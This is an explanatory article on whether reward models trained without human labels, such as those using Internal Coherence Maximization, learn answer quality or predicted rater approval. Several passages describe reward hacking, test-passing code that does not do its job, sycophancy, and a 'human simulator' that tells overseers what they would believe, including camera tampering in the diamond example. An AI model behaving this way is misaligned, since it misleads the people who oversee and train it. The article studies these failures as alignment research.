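# Do Reward Models Trained Without Human Labels Learn Output Quality or Predicted Human Approval?

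## Reward models, human labels and two meanings of "better"

A reward model scores or compares the outputs of an AI system, and its scores serve as the training signal for another model. Companies that build chatbots use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can look at two answers and say which they prefer. From many thousands of such choices, a reward model learns to score any answer. Training a reward model on human preferences and then using it to train a chatbot is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It contributed greatly to ChatGPT's success, and developers of assistants still rely on it.

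Since 2025, several research groups have built reward models without human labels. It is hard to tell whether such a model tracks which answer is better or only which answer people would tend to like, because the two are usually the same.

### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, with or without a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" An older model named Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's answer.

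The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer currently scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The formula turns this gap of 1 into a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will choose Ramaphosa. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the rater chose Zuma. An optimizer adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. A choice of Ramaphosa pushes the gap slightly wider, and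 a choice of Zuma pushes it narrower nearly three times as strongly. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

Inverting the formula shows what the scores mean. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting score gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. The fitting procedure estimates how people vote, so truth and usefulness affect the score only as far as raters respond to them. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a hidden measure of a response's quality, which is a common description but adds an assumption.

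### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The assistant in training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less so. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the assistant as it was at the start, and they subtract a penalty for drifting away from it, since an assistant that drifts far enough will hit on responses that the reward model scores wrongly. In symbols, the assistant $\pi$ maximizes

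$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen copy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart, and $\tau$ the price of moving. The exact optimum has a simple form: it multiplies the probability that the frozen copy gave to each response by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales. With $\tau = 1$, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by 2.7. With $\tau = 0.1$ it multiplies them by about 22,000.

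Training therefore amplifies small biases in a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this stage of training, describes a case in which the reward combines a score for correct answers with a score for putting the answer in the required format, on problems the model cannot yet solve. The format score rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero.

### Why drop the human labels?

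Cost is the most obvious reason to train reward models without human labels. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments have high noise and low bias, and AI judgments the reverse. "Low bias" seems generous, since Lambert also notes that raters are known to favor flattery, long answers and certain kinds of formatting.

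Human preference labels are noisy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed, without warning, the response the participant had rejected, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is the "morning star", then praised the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. The missed swaps are stronger evidence that people's reasons are loosely tied to their choices than that the choices are random. A more direct measure of the noise is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

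Hiring more raters can correct for random noise. If each rater independently picks the better answer 60% of the time, the majority of a panel of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. But if each rater picks it only 45% of the time, because something in the worse answer appeals to people, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time, and a larger panel is wrong even more often.

Tasks that raters cannot judge are of this second sort, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with such tasks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They argue that as tasks get harder, models can copy the mistakes in human demonstrations or learn to exploit the flaws in human feedback. Their alternative starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text and not yet trained as an assistant.

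A base model continues documents. Lambert prompts one, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model with further training as an assistant, answers in two sentences and stops. Both models had learned the fact. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge it already has, rather than teaching it something new. Wen and colleagues argue that base models already represent concepts such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so training only needs to bring them out. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that do not contradict each other and that a base model can predict from one another.

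These methods are called "label-free", but the term means only that they use no human judgments on the task's own examples. Human judgments can still enter by other routes, most obviously through the base model's pretraining data, which includes product reviews, marked homework, forum votes and many arguments. A model could learn from this data what makes an answer right, but it could equally learn what makes people approve of it.

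### Quality and approval

Output quality is how well a response meets the standard that matters for the task, whether or not raters can tell. Predicted approval is a model's estimate of which response a typical human rater would prefer.

The two meanings of "better" coincide on the South African question. Zuma had left office in 2018, so the Ramaphosa answer was better, and the rater chose it. A reward model would score that answer higher whether it tracked quality, approval or only length, because the Ramaphosa answer was also longer.

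Suppose a shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25%, then raises the new price by 25%, and a user asks what the coat costs now. One answer is just "$75." The other compliments the user on the question, explains in three fluent sentences that a cut and a rise of the same percentage cancel out, and concludes in bold that the coat is back at $80. The first answer is right, because 80 × 0.75 is 60 and 60 × 1.25 is 75. A rater with many answers left to judge may well skip the calculation and choose the friendlier one. If 60 raters in 100 do, a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model scores the wrong answer ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the right one. At $\tau = 0.1$, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 58.

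Researchers can construct such pairs deliberately. The chat portion of the benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs correct GPT-4o responses with copies containing inserted factual errors, which people checked were present. The benchmark doesn't measure how often ordinary raters miss such errors, but there are signs that raters underweight them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a regression of raters' overall scores on ten types of error. Refusing to answer counted most, and factual errors and inconsistency counted much less, though the raters also had trouble telling types of error apart. Approval can also diverge from quality when a response agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward model can learn that agreement is good when raters reward responses that go along with a false premise.

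The disagreement set consists of the pairs in which raters prefer the worse response. It includes the coat question (on the assumed vote) but not the South African question. Outside this set, a model that perfectly tracks quality and one that perfectly tracks approval always pick the same response, so more pairs from outside it cannot distinguish them. The set's size depends on the task and the raters. It is presumably almost empty for questions about capital cities and much larger for long proofs or a thousand lines of code. Finding the pairs in it requires a way to determine the right answer without relying on the raters.

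### Length, and one person's taste

A reward model may also have learned neither quality nor predicted approval, but a surface feature. Length is the one researchers have studied most. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives the example of a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise and a 41-word rewrite that adds jogging, cortisol and "muscular fortification" to much the same message. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are overrepresented among the "chosen" answers in preference data, so length does help predict the labels. Wu found that reward models relied more on length as the labels got worse. Even when half the labels were flipped at random, so that they carried no information, the trained model still ranked responses partly by length.

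The effect on accuracy can be large. RM-Bench has an easy split, in which style favours the correct response, and a hard split, in which it favours the wrong one. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an ordinary reward model picks the correct response 87.6% of the time on the easy split and 42.0% on the hard split. The bias can favour either longer or shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, on school maths problems, a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, did far better when the correct solution was wordy (83.7%) than when it was concise (49.5%). The newer Skywork-Qwen-8B did better when the correct solution was concise (84.9% against 71.0%).

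A reward model's preference for features such as length may not amount to predicting approval, even if people like long answers. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers from Arena, a site where the public votes between chatbots' answers. They used pairs in which style and the vote favoured different answers. Four of the five models matched the vote less than 37% of the time. Their scores usually followed style instead, so style was a poor predictor of approval on these pairs too.

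One person's private taste is different from both output quality and typical human approval. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which one poem in each pair mentions the sun, and they always labeled that poem the better one. The rule is consistent, and someone could sincerely hold it. But it has nothing to do with how good the poems are, and a typical rater would not guess it.

### When no fact settles the matter

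Poems raise a further difficulty because people dispute what makes one good. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both results, and asked which was better. Readers can't look up the answer as they could look up the name of a president. Political advice is similar, since whether a voter should put lower taxes ahead of better hospitals depends on what the voter cares about, and well-informed people will go on disagreeing.

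For tasks like these, someone has to choose "the standard that matters". It might be the judgment of a panel of poets, or the user's own view after a week's thought. For a commercial assistant it is often company policy. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that the preferences behind a reward model also cover matters such as which requests to refuse, and that these depend on the application and the organization that runs it. Once the standard is what some group of people would endorse, quality is also a kind of approval, but from someone other than the typical rater, and the disagreement set exists only relative to that choice of judge. Many ordinary requests mix the two situations. A letter to a landlord can misstate the law, which raters may miss, and it can strike the wrong tone, which can be judged mostly by readers' opinions.

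## How Internal Coherence Maximization labels preference pairs

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses a base model to label preference pairs. The labels replace raters' choices in standard reward model training. Wen and colleagues published the method in June 2025 and revised their paper in January 2026, adding results for a variant that handles larger datasets. ICM consists of a prompt that turns each pair into a true-or-false question, a score for a whole set of answers, and a search for a set that scores well.

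### The prompt

The pairs in Wen and colleagues' main preference experiment come from Alpaca, a public dataset of user requests with two assistant responses to each. One request is for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. In Response A, the assistant says the puzzle is done and attached. In Response B, it explains that a sudoku has 81 squares in a 9 × 9 grid and begins to describe the steps. The prompt contains the request, both responses, the claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the unfinished sentence "I think this Claim is", in that order. ICM uses the probabilities the base model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word. A second prompt makes the opposite claim, that B is better than A.

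The prompt describes what the labels should capture only with the words "more helpful and harmless". It contains no definition of helpfulness, no scoring guide, and no example judged by a person. For a larger experiment on Anthropic's own data, Wen and colleagues asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, acknowledges that the method still needs human input such as a task description.

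ICM can be applied to a different task by changing the claim in its template. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) kept the template and used moral statements as claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to predict which of two responses a particular type of user would prefer, for instance someone who likes short answers with the facts first. That target was explicitly a form of predicted approval, for one kind of user instead of a typical rater, but the algorithm and its starting settings were the same.

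A commenter on Wen and colleagues' announcement who had replicated the method wrote that much of its success came from "semantic anchors" such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", along with the consistency rule described below. The commenter also asked the model to explain its labels every hundred calls. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the model described a division between accurate statements and myths. On a set of everyday dilemmas, it described restraint and self-care on one side and assertive, duty-bound risk-taking on the other. That is a real division, but neither side is obviously better. A model's account of its own labels is weak evidence of how it chose them, though these accounts fit the examples the commenter listed.

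Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the prompt in the released code ended with a space, which reduced accuracy. Llama models normally attach a space to the start of the next word, so a separate space in their training text mostly comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued "1300KM from Spain" instead of naming Paris. Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained randomly labeled ones.

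### Mutual predictability

The main part of the score measures how well the base model can infer each label from all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

$D$ is the set of $N$ labeled examples. Each $x_i$ contains the request, the two responses and the claim, and $y_i$ is its current label, True or False. $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ is all the labeled examples except this one, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the base model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the label. To compute one term, ICM writes the other $N-1$ examples and their labels into a prompt, adds $x_i$ at the end, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to $y_i$. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the best possible total is 0.

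Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four examples that contrast honesty with lying and correct code with hacking tests, which means writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. The same contrasts could form four preference pairs. In pairs 1 and 2, one response tells the truth and the other lies. In pairs 3 and 4, one response contains working code and the other contains code that only passes the tests. The better response is A in pairs 1 and 3 and B in pairs 2 and 4. The probabilities below are invented to show how the score behaves.

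| Labels for "A is better", pairs 1 to 4 | What the labels amount to | Probability of each label given the other three | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | Honesty and working code are better | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, True | The same, except that hacked code wins in pair 4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | −3.84 |
| False, True, False, True | Lying and hacked code are better | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −1.43 |
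| True, True, True, True | Whichever response the claim favors is better | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.89 |

The first set of labels scores best because one idea, cheating, explains all four. Hacking tests and lying are both cheating, so the labels on the honesty pairs help predict the labels on the code pairs. Changing a single label lowers the score considerably, because the changed label is hard to predict and makes the other three harder to predict.

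The third set reverses every label in the first, so its pattern is just as regular. It scores worse in the table only because the probabilities were invented on the assumption that the phrase "more helpful and harmless" makes the model more likely to prefer the honest answers. Without such a phrase, the two sets would probably score about the same.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares this sum with the joint probability of all the labels, where the model predicts the first label without seeing any others, the second from the first, and so on. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide evenly among four combinations without mayonnaise, one of which is mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. The joint score, in base-2 logarithms, is −1.74 for mayonnaise on both and −2.51 for mustard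 with ketchup. Mutual predictability is 0 for mayonnaise on both, because either choice makes the other certain, and −2 for mustard with ketchup. If only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both, mutual predictability would still be 0, but the joint score would fall to −6.64. A set of labels can therefore have very high mutual predictability even if the base model initially gives a low probability to the idea behind it.

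Qiu and colleagues add that conditioning on every other label takes a lot of compute, which limits ICM to tasks with a few possible answers. Preference labeling fits this limit because each question has only two possible answers.

### One label for everything

The easiest way to make labels predictable is to make them all the same. After two hundred examples that end in "True", a base model will tend to predict "True" again, whatever the next two responses contain.

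*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) named this tendency majority label bias. When one label was more common among the four worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, the model leaned heavily toward it. On factual questions, it repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, though one of them was correct only 24.7% of the time. Newer models show the same bias to varying degrees. In *BiasICL* (2025), vision-language models diagnosed medical images, and the share of positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples in the prompt. In *Beyond Performance* (2024), an imbalance among eight examples usually mattered little for Llama-2 and Mistral models unless it was extreme, and giving every pair the same label is the most extreme imbalance possible.

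To rule this out, Wen and colleagues add a count of contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_{i,\,j} c_{ij}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ each run over all $N$ examples, and $c_{ij}$ compares the labels of examples $i$ and $j$. Wen and colleagues describe $c$ as a consistency check, but the count only works if $c$ is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise. For preference pairs, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. Read literally, this rule allows both to be False, so a double False must also count as a contradiction to rule out labeling every example False. For math problems, two solutions with different final answers cannot both be right.

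The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of mutual predictability against contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$, which gives the penalty surprisingly little force if the formula means exactly what it says. Take 128 preference pairs, each with its mirrored claim, for 256 examples. Suppose sensible labels have a typical probability of 0.75 and "True for everything" has 0.98. The sensible labels score about −3,680. "True for everything" scores about −260 for predictability and loses another 256 points for contradictions, since the double sum counts each of the 128 twice, and it still wins easily. If $\mathcal{P}_\theta$ were an average instead of a sum, the sensible labels would win by about −14 to −257. The chosen value of $\alpha$ makes more sense for an average, so the working code may well differ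 from the printed formula. Either way, Wen and colleagues found that the penalty was not enough by itself and that maximizing $U$ still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

Wen and colleagues then tested the search without the rule. On TruthfulQA the results were only moderately worse, because the search seldom ended with the same label everywhere. On Alpaca it almost always did. They do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that the base model can tell more from the content alone on TruthfulQA. If a claim says that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, the model has good grounds to predict "False" even after a long run of "True". It is much harder to tell which of two chatty answers is more helpful, so the model is more likely to follow the pattern of the labels. This fits the accuracy of the Llama base models without any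 examples, which was about 60% on TruthfulQA and 50%, or chance, on Alpaca.

The TruthfulQA figure is also harder to interpret because its consistency rule uses the answer key. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the labels for two answers to the same question are consistent if they match when both answers are right or both are wrong, and differ when only one is right. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and a group of the candidate answers share the same correct label. The rule forces the model to label them all True or all False, so if one is obviously wrong, the others must be wrong too. The rule for preference pairs does not need the answer key, since anyone can tell that two opposite claims conflict without knowing which is right.

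The preference rule excludes very little, because it only requires opposite claims about a pair of responses to get opposite labels. This blocks labels that depend on which response the claim names first. Labels based on "the longer response is better" or "the response that flatters the user is better" still pass without contradiction.

### The search

With 2,048 training examples, as in the Alpaca experiment, there are $2^{2048}$ possible sets of labels, so ICM looks for a good set without trying them all. It gives random labels to eight examples, repairs any contradictions among them, and then repeats four steps:

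1. Pick an example at random. It may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabeled examples with a logical link to a labeled one get about 100 times the usual chance, so once "A is better than B" has a label, "B is better than A" tends to come up soon.
2. Give the example whichever label the base model finds more probable in view of all the current labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination of labels for those two examples and keep the best, provided that it raises $U$.
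4. Compare $U$ before and after. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell, keep the change only with a certain probability.

Because the repair comes before the comparison, the search can change old labels that are wrong. If it has mislabeled several related examples in a consistent way, a correct label for a new example will clash with them, and a comparison without the repair would probably reject the correct label.

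The last step comes from simulated annealing, a standard search technique that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. If the score falls by an amount $\Delta$ (a negative number), the search keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$. The "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and drops with the number of steps $n$:

$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99 \log n}\right)$$

At the first step, the search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 2 points. The chance falls to 33% by step 100, when the temperature is 1.8, and to 21% by step 1,000. The temperature falls with the logarithm of the step number, so slowly that it never gets near its stated minimum of 0.01. The search therefore becomes more selective but still accepts some small losses at the end.

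Starting with eight labels is a compromise between starting with none and labeling every example. With no labels, the model has no examples to learn the task from and performs close to chance. When Wen and colleagues labeled every example at the start, either randomly or with the model's own unaided guesses, the search often got stuck. Eight bad labels do much less harm because later steps can overturn them. In a test on TruthfulQA where all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

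The weight $\alpha$ needs some adjustment by hand. A high value usually gives better labels, but it also magnifies every loss in predictability, so the search may reject so many changes that it makes little progress. In such cases Wen and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ to 20 or 30, based only on the speed of the search, not on accuracy on labeled data. Mahbub and colleagues found that one configuration worked across their four datasets, though they warn that very different tasks may need new settings.

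The search is slow because every comparison requires a new score. Scoring 128 labeled examples once takes 128 runs of the model, each with a long prompt that leaves out one label. Wen and colleagues report about two search steps per example on a set of 128 Alpaca examples, or about 256 steps. If the labeled set has 64 examples on average during the search, those steps require at least 16,000 runs. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four high-end graphics processors, and Mahbub and colleagues report four to six hours per search.

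### Fine-tuning in place of a long prompt

The prompt must hold every labeled example at once, so the method also fails on long texts. A single conversation in the data used to train a commercial assistant can be thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. For such data, Wen and colleagues replace the long prompt with fine-tuning, which is further training on the labeled examples that updates the model's weights.

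An exact version would have to fine-tune a separate model for each example, training it on all the other examples. The scalable variant leaves out a whole group at a time. It first labels every example with the base model's unaided guess and repairs the contradictions, then randomly divides the data into groups called folds. With 5,000 examples and ten folds, it would fine-tune a copy of the model on 4,500 examples and use it to relabel the other 500, repeating this for each fold so that every example gets a new label from a model that did not train on it. After repairing contradictions within each fold, it merges the labels, trains the model on the merged set, and starts another round with a new division.

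Opposite claims about the same two responses always go into the same fold. Otherwise, a copy of the model could train on "A is better than B: True" and then label the opposite claim from memory.

The repair is also simpler than in the original search. Among logically linked claims, the variant keeps the label the model is most confident in and changes the others to fit. Suppose the model gives "True" an 80% probability for "A is better than B" and a 70% probability for "B is better than A". The variant keeps the first label and changes the second to "False". A model that leans toward "True" on every claim can still produce useful labels this way, because the lean raises both probabilities and the choice depends on which is higher.

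The variant never calculates $U$, has no temperature, and accepts every new label after the repair. It also starts from unaided guesses on the whole dataset, which often left the original search stuck. Wen and colleagues present it as an approximation to the same objective, since labels are by definition mutually predictable if a model can predict them after training on the others. In practice it is repeated self-training, with the consistency rule applied in every round. They used it to label the preference data for reward models based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet.

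## Theory: why coherence alone cannot tell quality from predicted approval

ICM's score rewards mutual predictability and penalizes contradictions. The penalty cannot distinguish output quality from predicted approval, since labels based on either contain no contradictions. Mutual predictability can distinguish them, but it favors whichever one the base model predicts more easily, and nothing in the method guarantees that this is quality.

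### Every ranking passes the consistency rule

Suppose someone gives each response a number and labels "A is better than B" True whenever A has the higher number. The opposite claim is then False, so the labels never conflict. The number could measure correctness, the share of raters who would choose the response, or its length. On the coat question, the bare "$75" scores higher than the other response on correctness and lower on approval and length, yet ICM counts zero contradictions in all three cases.

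The labels don't have to come from a ranking. Someone could label each pair by tossing a coin and still satisfy the consistency rule, as long as the opposite claim gets the opposite label. For 100 pairs, $2^{100}$ sets of labels, or about $10^{30}$, satisfy the rule. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when several values of it fit all the available evidence equally well, so the intended preference is unidentifiable under the consistency rule alone.

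A stricter coherence rule could require transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. This applies only where a dataset compares three or more responses to one prompt, and Alpaca has two. Majority votes by human raters can break the rule. If three raters rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But a model that predicts approval with a single score per response can never produce such a cycle, so transitivity would not distinguish it from a model that scores quality.

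### What mutual predictability rewards

In a simplified example with invented numbers, raters would choose the better response on 90 of 100 preference pairs, so quality and approval give those pairs the same labels. The other 10 pairs are the disagreement set. The base model gives each of the 90 shared labels a probability of 0.9 given all the other labels. On the disagreement set, it gives each quality label 0.6 when the remaining labels follow quality, and each approval label 0.8 when the remaining labels follow approval. These two figures need not add up to 1, because the prompt contains different labels in each case. For simplicity, the example uses one claim per pair.

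| Labels follow | 90 shared pairs | 10 pairs in the disagreement set | Sum of logarithms | Sum × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 90 × ln 0.9 = −9.48 | 10 × ln 0.6 = −5.11 | −14.59 | −730 |
| Approval | 90 × ln 0.9 = −9.48 | 10 × ln 0.8 = −2.23 | −11.71 | −586 |

Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so with $\alpha = 50$ the approval labels score about 144 points higher. If the 0.6 and the 0.8 are swapped, the quality labels score higher by the same margin. The shared pairs add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the margin.

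The shared labels cancel only if they are equally predictable alongside either set of labels. Perhaps the 10 approval labels make it slightly harder for the model to infer what the other 90 have in common. If each shared label had a probability of 0.93 alongside the quality labels and still 0.90 alongside the approval labels, quality would score slightly higher, −11.64 against −11.71. A small effect on many pairs can outweigh a large one on a few, but it could just as easily favor approval.

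The search may also stop at the set with the lower score. Once the labels follow quality, each quality label in the disagreement set has a probability of 0.6, against 0.4 for the alternative, so the search keeps it. It never tries changing all ten labels together. The outcome therefore depends on the early labels. Because 90% of the pairs fit both readings, the labels in the prompt give the model little evidence for choosing between them when the first pair from the disagreement set comes up. Its answer depends mostly on what its pretraining associated with phrases like "more helpful and harmless".

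### The human simulator and the direct translator

The worry that a model might learn what people would believe instead of what is true is older than ICM. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any series of actions, and people judge whether the forecast video looks good. A plan too complicated for people to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow to forecast the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine training another component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

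People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter can fit those answers. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude after watching the video. When people judge the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

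For a reward model, the direct translator corresponds to scoring quality as the model understands it, and the human simulator to predicting approval. Ordinary training on raters' choices penalizes a quality-tracking model on every pair in the disagreement set. ICM removes that penalty, which is an advantage over human labels. But quality and predicted approval still agree on all the other pairs, so something other than the data has to determine which one the model learns. Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They were looking for ways a training strategy could fail, and did not estimate how likely each failure was.

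### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get at a model's knowledge without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It feeds both texts to a language model and records the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally. It subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts and of the "No" texts from their own groups, so that the word itself does not swamp everything else. Then it fits a probe, a simple function that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. For each question, the probe minimizes

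$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" text. The left term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right term is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25.

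Burns and colleagues assumed that truth obeys these rules and that few other features in a language model do. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. The loss does not determine which end of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better one. They also sketched a way to identify the "true" end without labels, using conjunctions, which are true only if both halves are. This method could not distinguish the model's view of the truth from a consistent person's view.

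Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize this loss by reporting an arbitrary property of the question. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The left term becomes $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The right term is also 0, because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0, so the loss is at its minimum. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, some probe sorts them that way with exactly the same loss.

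These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues make this point themselves. They add that the result depends on the prompt, the optimizer and the model, and that there is no robust argument that any of these will favor knowledge.

They then tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In one experiment they appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that contained movie reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or the opposite, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another,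 the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while simpler unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right one.

The probe in the Alice experiments seems to act as a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues caution that in the movie experiment it may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the proposed answer. That explanation does not fit the company experiment, where Alice has not yet given an opinion on the text in question, though a probe could get the same result by reacting to the topic.

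### From true-or-false claims to comparisons

Farquhar and colleagues' proof also applies to preferences. If the two answers are "Response A is better" and "Response B is better", and $h$ is 1 when Response A is longer, then a probe that tracks length reaches a loss of zero. A probe that predicts which response raters would choose also reaches a loss of zero.

Comparisons also have less logical structure than factual claims. The claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach conflicts with other claims about seeds, light and stomach acid. Burns and colleagues suggest adding more consistency constraints, and with enough of them a false belief might eventually conflict with a true one. A preference for longer answers creates no such conflict, because comparisons only have to be asymmetric and transitive, and ranking responses by any score satisfies both rules. To create a conflict,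 someone would have to add a rule that links comparisons to facts, for example that a response with a wrong final answer cannot beat one with the right answer. That rule would connect the label on the coat question to the model's arithmetic, but it would not help with the tone of a letter to a landlord.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra rules will be enough even for facts, because a simulated person's beliefs can obey the same rules as knowledge. They also doubt that a model has so few features of this kind that researchers could list and check them one by one, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people should help it predict internet text.

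Another difference is that quality allows ties. "Are cats mammals?" has one right answer, but two responses can be equally good, and then "A is better" and "B is better" are both false. CCS and ICM still pick a winner. Burns and colleagues restricted their method to questions with well-defined answers and left less clear-cut ones to future work. Raters who have to choose between tied responses will also pick one, but since the responses don't differ in quality, any pattern in the labels must come from style or taste.

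The CCS loss treats each question separately, so a probe that matched a hundred coin tosses would score as well as one that matched the truth. This part of the result does not carry over to ICM, which scores how well each label can be predicted from the others. Labels from coin tosses would each have a probability of about 0.5, for a total log probability of −69.3 on 100 pairs, compared with −14.6 for the quality labels in the example above.

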